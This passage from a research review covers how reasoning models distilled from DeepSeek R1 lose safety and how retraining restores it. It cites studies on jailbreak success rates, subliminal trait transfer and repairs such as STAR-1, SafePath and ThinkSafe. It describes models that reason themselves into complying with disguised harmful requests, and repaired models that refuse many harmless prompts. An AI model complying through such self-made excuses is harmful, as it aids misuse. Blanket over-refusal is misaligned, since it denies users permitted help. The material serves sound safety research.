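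The two groups of students distilled from R1 changed in opposite directions in how they handled private data. If they had inherited R1's standards of behaviour, they should have changed in similar ways. After three examples of suitable refusals, the s1.1 models still leaked private data in 82.7 percent of cases, while DeepSeek's students did so in only 5.1 percent. Both groups had the same teacher, so the difference must have another cause, perhaps the general conversations in DeepSeek's data or the starting checkpoints.

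Some of the s1.1 results may reflect a general loss of ability from fine-tuning. The 1.5-billion-parameter version was scored as refusing all the short moral questions when given no examples, but this seems to be a failure to give the required verdict rather than caution. It also solved 42.4 percent of MATH500 problems, compared with 49.8 percent for the model it started from.

Kini and colleagues attribute the higher toxicity in the RL group to RL itself, which is doubtful for at least DeepScaleR-1.5B. Its score of 23.6 is nearly the same as the 23.3 of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model it was trained from, so its toxicity probably predates the RL.

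The study also measured how far each 1.5-billion-parameter model had drifted from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. If P is the reasoning model, Q the instruct model and x a prompt, the drift is

D(P‖Q) = average of log [P(y | x) / Q(y | x)] over responses y written by P

The drift is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as P writes responses that have a low probability under Q. On the short moral questions it was about 410 for s1.1, 27 for DeepSeek's student and 19 for DeepScaleR. Kini and colleagues found that larger drift tended to go with larger losses, as erosion would predict, but they describe the measure as diagnostic, not causal. Drift is summed over tokens, so a model that writes long traces gets a high value even if the probability of each token has changed only a little.

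### Training on a teacher's refusals

A student can become less safe even when it is trained only on a cautious teacher's responses to harmful prompts. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make three small instruct models as cautious as OpenAI's o1-mini by fine-tuning them on its responses to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They then tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses, which was 3.1 for o1-mini.

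| Student | Before training | After all responses | After simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Llama's increase in the middle column could be chance, but the increases for Gemma and Qwen persisted when the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds. Both models ended up less safe than their teacher and than they were before training, as R1-Distill-Llama-70B did on AirBench. LoRA does not explain the result, since training all of Gemma's parameters also raised its unsafe responses, to 19.8 percent.

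Zhang, Liu and colleagues partly attribute the weaker safety to what they call boundary responses, in which o1-mini discusses a sensitive subject, such as controversial history or unsafe role-play, at some length while staying safe. A language model used as a judge classified 33 percent of the responses as boundary responses and 57 percent as simple refusals. After training on the simple refusals alone, Llama and Qwen were safer than before fine-tuning, but Gemma was still less safe. Some of the improvement may be due to the smaller dataset, which meant less training.

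The content of the training examples matters as well as fine-tuning itself. But a student model can be unsafe even if its teacher is safe, because it may learn to engage with dangerous subjects without learning where the teacher would stop. R1 also tends to answer sensitive questions with warnings instead of refusing outright, so training on those answers could have a similar effect.

General disruption is also part of the explanation. All three students became worse at primary-school mathematics, and leaving out the boundary responses did not prevent this. Llama's score, for example, fell from 70.4 percent to 62.6 percent after training on all the responses and to 61.5 percent after training on the simple refusals.

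### Answers about China, and the name DeepSeek

R1's answers on Chinese political subjects are so unusual that if its students give the same answers, they probably learned them from DeepSeek's data. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) looked for prompts that R1 censors and other models answer. An existing set of 1,156 prompts about sensitive Chinese topics was unsuitable because OpenAI's o3-mini refused about 83 percent of them, many of them harmful in their own right. They therefore discarded any prompt that o3-mini, GPT-4o or Llama 3 8B flagged as unsafe. They ended up with about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censors, roughly 90 percent of them from Reddit and Twitter posts.

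R1 leaves its reasoning trace empty in all these cases. It answers 97.3 percent of the prompts with a standard positive statement about China and refuses the other 2.7 percent. For instance, it responds to a question about the history of Taiwan's independence movement with a paragraph asserting that Taiwan has always belonged to China, and it apologizes and refuses when asked to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square.

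Such stock phrases can also appear where they make no sense. Zhou and colleagues asked R1 why purple carrots should not get visas to enter the United States, a nonsense question from a test of over-refusal. R1 replied that the People's Republic of China "consistently advocates for the principle of equality".

Naseh and colleagues also ran their prompts on all six of DeepSeek's original students and quote one that refuses while calling itself DeepSeek-R1. The name is stronger evidence of inheritance than the refusal. Alibaba and Meta had trained the models DeepSeek started from before R1 came out, so the students must have learned the name from DeepSeek's data, which included questions about the model itself. A political refusal from a Qwen student is more ambiguous, because Alibaba's own online chatbot shows similar censorship. The same refusal from a Llama student would be harder to explain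 without DeepSeek's data.

These traits come from ordinary imitation, in which the student learns to repeat answers that its training examples probably contained. They show that DeepSeek's students could learn R1's behaviour on sensitive subjects when the data covered it, although the behaviour they learned here was a habit of refusing.

R1's empty traces also make it more plausible that DeepSeek's students learned to treat an empty trace as a cue to refuse, which would help explain why skipping the trace makes them so much safer.

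### Subliminal learning

A student might also inherit permissiveness in a way that no search of its training data would reveal. In July 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from a teacher's unrelated text. In the basic experiment, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes it, researchers tell the teacher, for example, that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune the student on these numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers enthusiastically that it is the cat. In principle, R1's mathematical traces could pass on the way it handles harmful requests in the same manner.

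Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and the student starting from the same model. A simplified version of the argument runs as follows. Let θ₀ be the shared starting parameters, and suppose that giving the teacher its trait changes them by a small amount d. The teacher's outputs then change by roughly Jd, where the matrix J records how strongly each output responds to each parameter. The student starts at θ₀ and takes one training step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. If the loss is half the squared difference between their outputs and the learning rate is η, that step is η JᵀJd. Its overlap with the teacher's own change is

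d · (η JᵀJd) = η ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The overlap is never negative, whatever the training text is about, so imitating the teacher's numbers tends to move the student in the direction that gave the teacher its trait. If the student starts from a different model, that direction no longer corresponds to any particular change in its parameters, and the guarantee disappears. The guarantee covers only a single small step, but *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports evidence from a small image-recognition network that the alignment can persist through longer training.

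R1 was built on DeepSeek-V3-Base, and its students were built on Qwen and Llama models with different sizes and pretraining. On Cloud and colleagues' account, hidden transfer from R1 to these students should not occur. In their experiments, the effect did not appear when teacher and student came from different base models.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) found the same contrast with an ability instead of a preference. The researchers trained a Qwen model to count letters, which it did with 97.6 percent accuracy, and collected its answers to unrelated instructions. A student that started from the same Qwen model gained 16.8 points in letter counting after training on those answers. A student from NVIDIA's Nemotron family scored 9.5 percent, against 9.3 for a control student that had learned from an untrained version of the teacher.

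The signal is also fragile. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys it.

The more recent *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) finds that subliminal learning can occur without a shared starting model, between models that differ in their initial parameters, pretraining text, size or architecture. Its experiments used small base models, some with only 160 million parameters. In at least some of the experiments, the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities for the next token, whereas DeepSeek's students saw only written text, which carries much less information.

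Subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples also cover a broad range. Hidden transfer from R1 is therefore unlikely but not impossible for DeepSeek's own students, and less likely for s1.1, which learned from only 1,000 technical problems.

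Even if subliminal learning did occur, the student would acquire whatever tendency R1 actually has, and R1 refuses most plain harmful requests. The conditions for subliminal learning were better in DeepSeek's own training of R1, where the company fine-tuned V3-Base on traces from R1-Zero, a model that had also started as V3-Base.

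## Can safety be restored without losing the reasoning?

Further training can make the distilled models refuse almost every plainly worded harmful request, and it usually lowers their reasoning scores by no more than a few points. But the repaired models often refuse harmless requests too and still comply with many disguised harmful ones, and these problems are harder to fix.

Researchers call the reasoning ability that a model loses in safety training the safety tax, the name it has in *Safety Tax* (2025). *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it through the change

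Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

where J is the model's reasoning performance, θ₀ its parameters before safety training and θ its parameters afterwards. If Δ is negative, the tax is the size of the drop, and otherwise there is no tax. This definition leaves out over-refusal, which is the larger cost in several studies.

### Five repairs on one model

In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained three of DeepSeek's distilled models on several kinds of safety data. The table gives their results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, in percent. The reasoning column shows the average score on four tests of mathematics and science.

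| Repair | What the model learns to write | StrongReject, harmful | WildJailbreak, harmful | Harmless prompts refused | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 54.0 | 49.7 | 0.4 | 67.7 |
| DirectRefusal | a refusal after a fixed trace | 0.6 | 32.6 | 50.0 | 62.9 |
| SafeChain | a stronger model's safe traces and answers | 46.3 | 42.5 | 1.6 | 64.1 |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 responses that reason from safety policies | 3.5 | 17.6 | 12.0 | 64.5 |
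| SafePath | a fixed opening about safety | 51.4 | 50.2 | 0.4 | 66.4 |
| ThinkSafe | refusals the model wrote itself | 26.5 | 21.2 | 1.6 | 67.6 |

STAR-1 made this model much safer than ThinkSafe did on plain requests, but ThinkSafe kept nearly all the reasoning and caused little over-refusal. ThinkSafe is Lee and colleagues' own method. The scoring may favour it slightly because Llama Guard 3, the classifier that judged the harmful prompts, also selected ThinkSafe's training examples.

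### Short refusals

DirectRefusal is the simplest repair. Its training examples pair harmful prompts with a fixed reasoning trace and a refusal, so the model learns to refuse without considering the request. *Safety Tax* tested it on models already trained to reason. Both DirectRefusal and SafeChain, which uses longer responses, lowered accuracy on three reasoning tests. DirectRefusal restored more safety than SafeChain but also lowered accuracy more.

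Lee and colleagues found that the method almost eliminated harmful answers to StrongReject prompts. However, the 8-billion-parameter model still answered a third of the jailbreaks harmfully and refused half of the harmless XSTest prompts. The model seems to have learned to react to alarming words, which XSTest's harmless prompts contain and jailbreaks can avoid.

Two experiments suggest that leaving reasoning out of the refusal examples is part of the problem. In one, Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning traces from ThinkSafe's refusals but kept those in its harmless examples. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the average of the harmful-answer and over-refusal rates rose from 19.1 to 33.7 percent, and the reasoning score fell from 67.6 to 64.1. They suspect that switching between thinking and not thinking disrupts the model's reasoning habits, though the experiment can't confirm this.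 The smallest Qwen3 model, however, became slightly safer without the traces.

Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, trained models to answer harmful prompts with an empty reasoning trace and a stock apology. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B became no safer on average, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score on MATH-500 fell from 92.2 to 52.2 percent. A model trained this way left the trace empty and refused when it recognised a request as harmful, but when it missed the harm it could reason as usual and comply. Jiang and colleagues had already found that DeepSeek's distilled models refuse almost every plain harmful request if someone else empties the trace. After this training, the model has to decide for itself when to leave the trace empty, which is harder.

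### Reasoned refusals from a stronger model

SafeChain, STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 train the student on responses in which a stronger model reasons before it answers. Jiang and colleagues built the SafeChain dataset. Later papers disagree about which model wrote its responses. Lee and colleagues name R1, whereas *Safety Tax* names a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, presumably the distilled Llama.

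SafeChain's selection rule may explain part of its weak effect. It takes five responses to each prompt and keeps the prompt only if a classifier rates all five as safe. If each response is safe with independent probability α, a prompt survives with probability

α⁵

which is 59 percent for α = 0.9 but only 3 percent for α = 0.5. The rule therefore discards most of the prompts that the teacher found difficult, and these are the ones a student most needs to learn from. SafeChain even made a safer model worse. Qwen3-8B, which is not distilled from R1, gave harmful answers to 4.5 percent of StrongReject requests before the training and 39.0 percent after it.

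*STAR-1* (2025) uses only 1,000 training examples. A larger model writes reasoning based on AI companies' usage policies, and another model selects the best results. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) uses about 15,000 training examples, which R1 wrote under instructions to look for legal and ethical risks and to refuse clearly when the risks were obvious. Zhang, Loye and colleagues tested both projects' published models on 50 AdvBench requests, first in their original form and then rewritten by two automated methods for getting past refusals. The reasoning column averages MATH-500, AIME 2024 and a programming test, and all results are in percent.

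| Model | ASR, average | Harmless prompts refused | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.3 | 0.8 | 58.4 |
| with STAR-1 | 18.7 | 34.0 | 58.9 |
| with RealSafe-R1 | 3.3 | 36.0 | 58.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 52.0 | 2.0 | 73.5 |
| with STAR-1 | 19.3 | 12.4 | 70.6 |
| with RealSafe-R1 | 5.3 | 16.0 | 72.3 |

None of the four repaired models complied with a plainly stated harmful request. When requests were rewritten, the stronger of the two rewriting methods still succeeded against the STAR-1 models 42 to 46 percent of the time, compared with 8 to 12 percent for RealSafe-R1. Reasoning scores barely changed, so the main drawback was that the models refused too many harmless requests, a problem that was worse in the smaller model.

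*RealSafe-R1* reports a similar pattern for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Its version had a harmfulness score of 0.00 on plain StrongReject requests, compared with 0.19 for a SafeChain version. It also scored higher on AIME 2024, with 50.6 percent compared with 40.5 percent. The paper reports that its models refuse substantially more safe prompts than the original models, but describes the overall trade-off as balanced.

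The STAR-1 results differ between studies. The published 7-billion-parameter model complied with none of 50 plain harmful requests and refused 34 percent of harmless ones. Lee and colleagues' version gave harmful answers to 47.9 percent of StrongReject requests and refused only 2.4 percent of harmless ones. The test sets differ, but a more likely reason is that Lee and colleagues used LoRA. It may have changed the 7-billion-parameter model too little to teach it to refuse either harmful or harmless requests. Knowing which method was used therefore does not reliably predict how safe the resulting model will be.

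Zhang, Lei and colleagues, who ran the Chinese-language tests, fine-tuned all the parameters of the whole R1 family on about 50,000 examples to restore safety. They mixed safety instructions with ordinary reasoning traces to preserve the models' reasoning. The table gives averages for the six distilled models, with the instruct models from the same families for comparison.

| Models | Risky content identified, % | Risky questions refused, % | Responsible guidance, % | Harmful responses, % |
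|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 76.2 | 60.7 | 55.6 | 5.6 |
| Distilled | 74.0 | 59.4 | 50.7 | 3.1 |
| Distilled and repaired | 83.1 | 66.9 | 65.9 | 1.6 |

The repaired models did better than the instruct models on every measure. Their reasoning changed little. Changes in MATH-500 scores ranged from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 1.1, and programming scores fell by 0.3 to 4.1 points. Zhang, Lei and colleagues state that refusals across the family, including R1, rose by 18.39 percent, but in their table the rate rises from 60.54 to 68.93 percent, or 8.39 points. They didn't test harmless questions that look risky, so some of the gain may come with over-refusal.

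### Why copying R1's safe answers is not enough

R1 refuses most plain harmful requests, so its safe responses could be good training data. To test this, Zhang, Loye and colleagues combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates and collected R1's responses. They removed the unsafe ones using a classifier that reads both the trace and the answer, then trained each student on 1,000 of the remaining responses plus 100 harmless examples.

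The training helped with plain requests but did much less against jailbreaks. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's attack success rate fell from 60 to 20 percent on plain requests, but only from 66 to 54 percent on the stronger jailbreak method. When Zhang, Loye and colleagues examined R1's traces, they found five patterns that could teach a student to comply:

| Pattern | What happens |
|---|---|
| Lack of safety awareness | the trace never identifies the request as harmful |
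| Strong vacillation | it debates whether to provide the harmful content |
| Weak vacillation | it rejects the harmful content but considers going along with the framing |
| Harmful additions | it includes useful details while discussing the danger |
| Inconsistency | the answer contradicts the conclusion of the trace |

Weak vacillation is the least obvious risk. For example, a jailbreak might ask for bomb-making instructions as part of a detective story. The model decides not to give the instructions, but then considers writing the scene without them. The result may be harmless, so a safety classifier accepts it. Filtering reduced most of the risky patterns, but the share of responses with weak vacillation rose from 33 to 66 percent.

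To test whether this mattered, Zhang, Loye and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on sets of 250 responses. When they removed every example with one of the other patterns but left weak vacillation, the attack success rate did not fall. When they also removed weak vacillation, it fell from 45 to 21 percent. They did not remove weak vacillation alone, so the other patterns may also do some harm when it is absent. Still, this is strong evidence that a student can learn unsafe behaviour from safe responses.

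Traces in which R1 decides to refuse and then reopens the question are the most direct link between its reflective style and its students' weaker safety. They train the student to reconsider refusals. The harm comes from reconsidering a refusal, not necessarily from words such as "Wait". When Jiang and colleagues made distilled models reason for longer, often by inserting "Wait", the models became safer. The results are compatible if more reflection helps a model that is about to comply but can reverse a decision to refuse.

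The problem isn't specific to R1 either. When the safe responses came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead, the 7-billion-parameter student's average attack success rate was 30 percent, only slightly lower than the 38 percent with R1's responses.

Discarding every risky example would have left only 6.6 percent of the data, so Zhang, Loye and colleagues changed the instructions to R1, the teacher model. They compared R1's ordinary safe responses with its responses to the RealSafe-R1 prompt and to a stricter prompt they wrote, which told R1 to refuse immediately without looking for other ways to help. They also had GPT-4o write short reasons for refusing, or check each request against a fixed list of harmful categories. The table averages the results for the 7-, 8- and 32-billion-parameter distilled models.

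| Safety examples | ASR, % | Harmless prompts refused, % | Reasoning, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4 | 1.8 | 59.7 |
| R1's ordinary safe responses | 35.1 | 1.6 | 59.0 |
| R1 with the RealSafe-R1 prompt | 10.9 | 5.1 | 60.2 |
| R1 with the stricter prompt | 5.3 | 6.4 | 58.1 |
| Short reasons from GPT-4o | 4.9 | 7.1 | 59.3 |
| Fixed checklist from GPT-4o | 4.7 | 7.6 | 59.2 |
| No reasoning | 41.6 | 5.1 | 52.4 |

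The results for the last three methods that include reasoning are too close to rank with only 50 requests. But GPT-4o's short examples averaged 155 tokens, compared with 566 for R1's ordinary safe responses, so a model evidently doesn't need long deliberation to recognise a reason to refuse.

Zhang, Loye and colleagues describe reasoning as largely unaffected, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama had a clear loss that the averages obscure. With the stricter prompt, its reasoning score fell 5.3 points, including a 7.4-point drop on MATH-500. The low over-refusal rates also need some caution because the 100 harmless training prompts came from XSTest, as did the 150 different prompts used for testing. This gave these models an advantage over STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 in the comparison. Leaving out the harmless examples raised over-refusal to as much as 54.7 percent.

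### A fixed opening about safety

Restoring safety may not require training on full responses if a few words at the start of a trace can change the rest. *SAFEPATH* (2025) trains a model to begin its reasoning on harmful prompts with an eight-token sentence, "Let's think about safety first". The training loss covers only this part of the trace, so the model does not have to imitate anyone else's reasoning.

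*SAFEPATH* reports that its method reduced harmful responses from R1-Distill-Llama-8B by up to 90.0 percent and blocked 83.3 percent of jailbreak attempts. The method needed about 300 times less compute than either DirectRefusal or SafeChain. Lee and colleagues found almost no benefit for the same model. Its rate of harmful answers on StrongReject fell from 54.0 to 51.4 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

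Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, found that a SafePath version of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was safe on every directly stated harmful request but refused 41.2 percent of the harmless XSTest prompts. Lee and colleagues had measured no over-refusal with the same method and starting model, but as with STAR-1, their LoRA training may have been too weak to teach the habit. The more successful training evidently makes the model less helpful, which *SAFEPATH*'s headline figures for safety and reasoning don't measure.

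### The model's own refusals

ThinkSafe is based on the idea that a distilled model may already be able to refuse harmful prompts. Lee and colleagues add an instruction before each harmful prompt, telling the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. They keep the responses that Llama Guard 3 classifies as safe, then train the model to give the same responses without the instruction. They also train it on its own ordinary responses to harmless prompts.

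Lee and colleagues give a mathematical reason for using the model's own text. Let p be the distribution of its ordinary responses to a prompt, α the share that the safety classifier accepts, and p⁺ the distribution of the accepted ones, so that p⁺(y) = p(y)/α for each accepted response y. For any training distribution r that contains only accepted responses,

KL(r‖p) = −log α + KL(r‖p⁺)

Kini and colleagues measured drift with KL. Replacing p(y) with α p⁺(y) gives the equation. The first term is the unavoidable drift from accepting only safe responses. The second is zero only when r equals p⁺, so the model's own safe responses require the least change.

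This doesn't prove that ThinkSafe preserves reasoning best. The instruction to refuse changes which responses the model writes, so the training data for harmful prompts may differ from p⁺. Staying close to the original model also doesn't guarantee good test results. But the self-written examples are much easier for the model to predict. For Qwen3-1.7B, their perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts a text better, was 1.55, against 7.35 for STAR-1's examples.

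The method reduced harmful answers from DeepSeek's models but did not eliminate them. On StrongReject, the harmful share fell from 63.6 to 41.9 percent in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 82.1 to 74.1 percent in the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Reasoning held steady in the larger model and rose by 3.5 points in the smaller. Lee and colleagues warn that the method assumes some earlier safety training, which models built from base checkpoints, like these two, may lack. That could explain their weaker results. Qwen3-8B, which already refused most plain requests, improved much more on jailbreaks, where its harmful answers fell from 38.4 to 7.4 percent.

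To test whether the source of the refusals matters, Lee and colleagues exchanged training data between two models of similar size, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B. Training on Qwen3's traces lowered the distilled model's combined average of harmful answers and over-refusal by 14.3 points, compared with 8.0 points from training on its own, but its reasoning got worse. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points when it trained on the distilled model's traces. Refusals from a different model family can therefore improve safety more than a model's own, but even a teacher of similar size may write in a way that disrupts the student's reasoning.

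Other methods also limit the disruption. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes RPSA, which freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. *SAVeR²* briefly fine-tunes the model on safety reasoning, then uses RL with automatically checkable rewards. RL can be slow, however. On the smallest Qwen3 model, Lee and colleagues found that an RL method took 21.3 hours, while ThinkSafe took about 3, including data generation. The RL-trained model reasoned slightly better but was less safe.

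*Safety for Whom?*, a follow-up by López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), shows that this approach can easily make a model refuse too much. They trained Qwen3-8B on its own refusals to teach it to refuse political manipulation. With a single attempt per prompt, 19.9 percent of the harmful prompts produced no usable refusal, so they retried with stronger instructions until only 0.2 percent lacked one. Unsafe responses on three general safety tests then fell from 26.3 to 0.1 percent, but the model refused 74 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 2 percent.

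The choice of harmless examples helped to control over-refusal. In a separate comparison, over-refusal fell from 15.2 to 5.2 percent when Qwen3-8B's own answers to harmless prompts replaced another model's. Adding closely matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts cut refusals on the harmless side from 32.9 to 4.2 percent, while refusals on the harmful side fell only from 91.9 to 87.7 percent.

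### Fifty safety examples in the reasoning data

Developers who train a new model can try to prevent the loss of safety instead of repairing it. Yong and Bach added 50 examples from STAR-1 to the 1,000 reasoning examples used to train s1.1-7B, then retrained the model from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Test | s1.1-7B, ASR % | With 50 safety examples, ASR % |
|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 80.2 | 4.9 |
| StrongReject with three kinds of attack | 85.4 to 92.1 | 14.3 to 16.8 |
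| WildJailbreak | 90.7 | 19.7 |

The retrained model gave safe answers to more than 95 percent of plain requests, and its accuracy on MATH-500 and a graduate-level science test did not fall. The same method lowered the attack success rate on StrongReject from 81.7 to 8.1 percent for a Llama 3 model that Yong and Bach had trained on s1 data.

Both experiments started from models that could already refuse, so the few safety examples mainly had to preserve that behaviour. The experiments don't show that 50 examples would be enough for DeepSeek's smaller distilled models, which were trained from base checkpoints.

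Training on the safety examples also left much of the unsafe reasoning in place, since about 37 percent of the model's safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking. Yong and Bach found that the model's internal compliance score had fallen, which may be why it responded safely even after making excuses to comply. A jailbreak that supplies a better excuse could still succeed, and the higher ASR on WildJailbreak is consistent with this.

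More examples of the same kind may not solve this. In Yong and Bach's comparison of Llama models, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 21.4 percent of the time after training on the full STAR-1 dataset, against 24.6 percent with 50 examples. RECAP, the strongest method in the comparison, lowered the rate to 11.3 percent. Yong and Bach suggest that the training data should include disguised requests. Their main tests of the retrained model covered reasoning and harmful requests but not harmless ones, so the effect on over-refusal is unclear.

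### Steering the first few steps

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeThink, a method that intervenes while the model reasons and leaves its parameters unchanged. A safety classifier scores each new step of the trace. If the score falls below a threshold, SafeThink rejects the step, inserts "Wait, think safely" and has the model try again.

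In tests on six models that reason about images as well as text, intervening in the reasoning trace cut the average attack success rate from 44.0 to 5.3 percent, while reasoning accuracy stayed at about 63.5 percent. Skipping the trace lowered the attack success rate only to 31.1 percent and reduced accuracy by 9 points. In three of the models, allowing interventions only in the first one to three steps was usually enough, probably because the rest of the trace follows the plan set in those steps.

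The phrase "Wait, think safely" made the next steps safe, but "Wait, think again" did not. Drawing up to 20 alternative steps and choosing the safest didn't work either, which suggests that these models rarely produce a safe continuation without a cue. Under a jailbreak, the model apparently needs a reason to reconsider whether it should help, as well as a general habit of reconsidering.

The exact number of steps may not carry over from these models to DeepSeek's distilled text models. Ghosal and colleagues chose the phrase using separate examples from the same four benchmarks, so other attacks may need different wording. Because these models' weights are public, a user who wants harmful answers can run one without the classifier. Safety training can also be undone, but that takes more work.

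### When the model has to infer the harmful aim

In most tests of these repairs, the harmful aim appears somewhere in the prompt, even if a jailbreak surrounds it with a story. Fu and colleagues tested prompts in which no single part states the aim and the model has to infer it by combining several pieces of information. They based the test on 100 AdvBench requests and compared R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with its SafePath and STAR-1 versions.

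| Model | Safe when the aim is stated, % | Safe when the aim must be inferred, % | Harmless prompts refused, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 72.0 | 34.2 | 1.6 |
| with SafePath | 100.0 | 82.3 | 41.2 |
| with STAR-1 | 100.0 | 55.0 | 36.4 |

Both repairs made responses safer when the aim of a request had to be inferred, but STAR-1 still left almost half of them unsafe, despite its perfect score when the aim was stated. SafePath did much better, perhaps because its opening makes the model think about safety before it has worked out the request. Its higher over-refusal suggests another explanation, that it refuses more requests of every kind.

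The scores may also overstate how well the models recognise harm. Fu and colleagues count a response as unsafe only if a judge gives it the maximum harmfulness score, so partial help with a harmful request counts as safe. A model can also appear safe because it failed to infer a prompt's harmful aim. The unrepaired model responded safely to 47.5 percent of the prompts that required the most inference but only 29.0 percent of the simplest, probably more because it misunderstood the harder prompts than because it was cautious.

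Much larger models have the same weakness. Across 15 leading models, the average safety score without added background text was 100 percent when the aim was stated and between 52 and 60 percent when it had to be inferred. Fu and colleagues checked three models more closely and found that failure to combine the information did not explain the gap. One of the three models, GPT-oss-20b, reconstructed harmless aims from similar pieces at least 95 percent of the time. The models could infer what someone wanted but didn't reliably assess whether to help.
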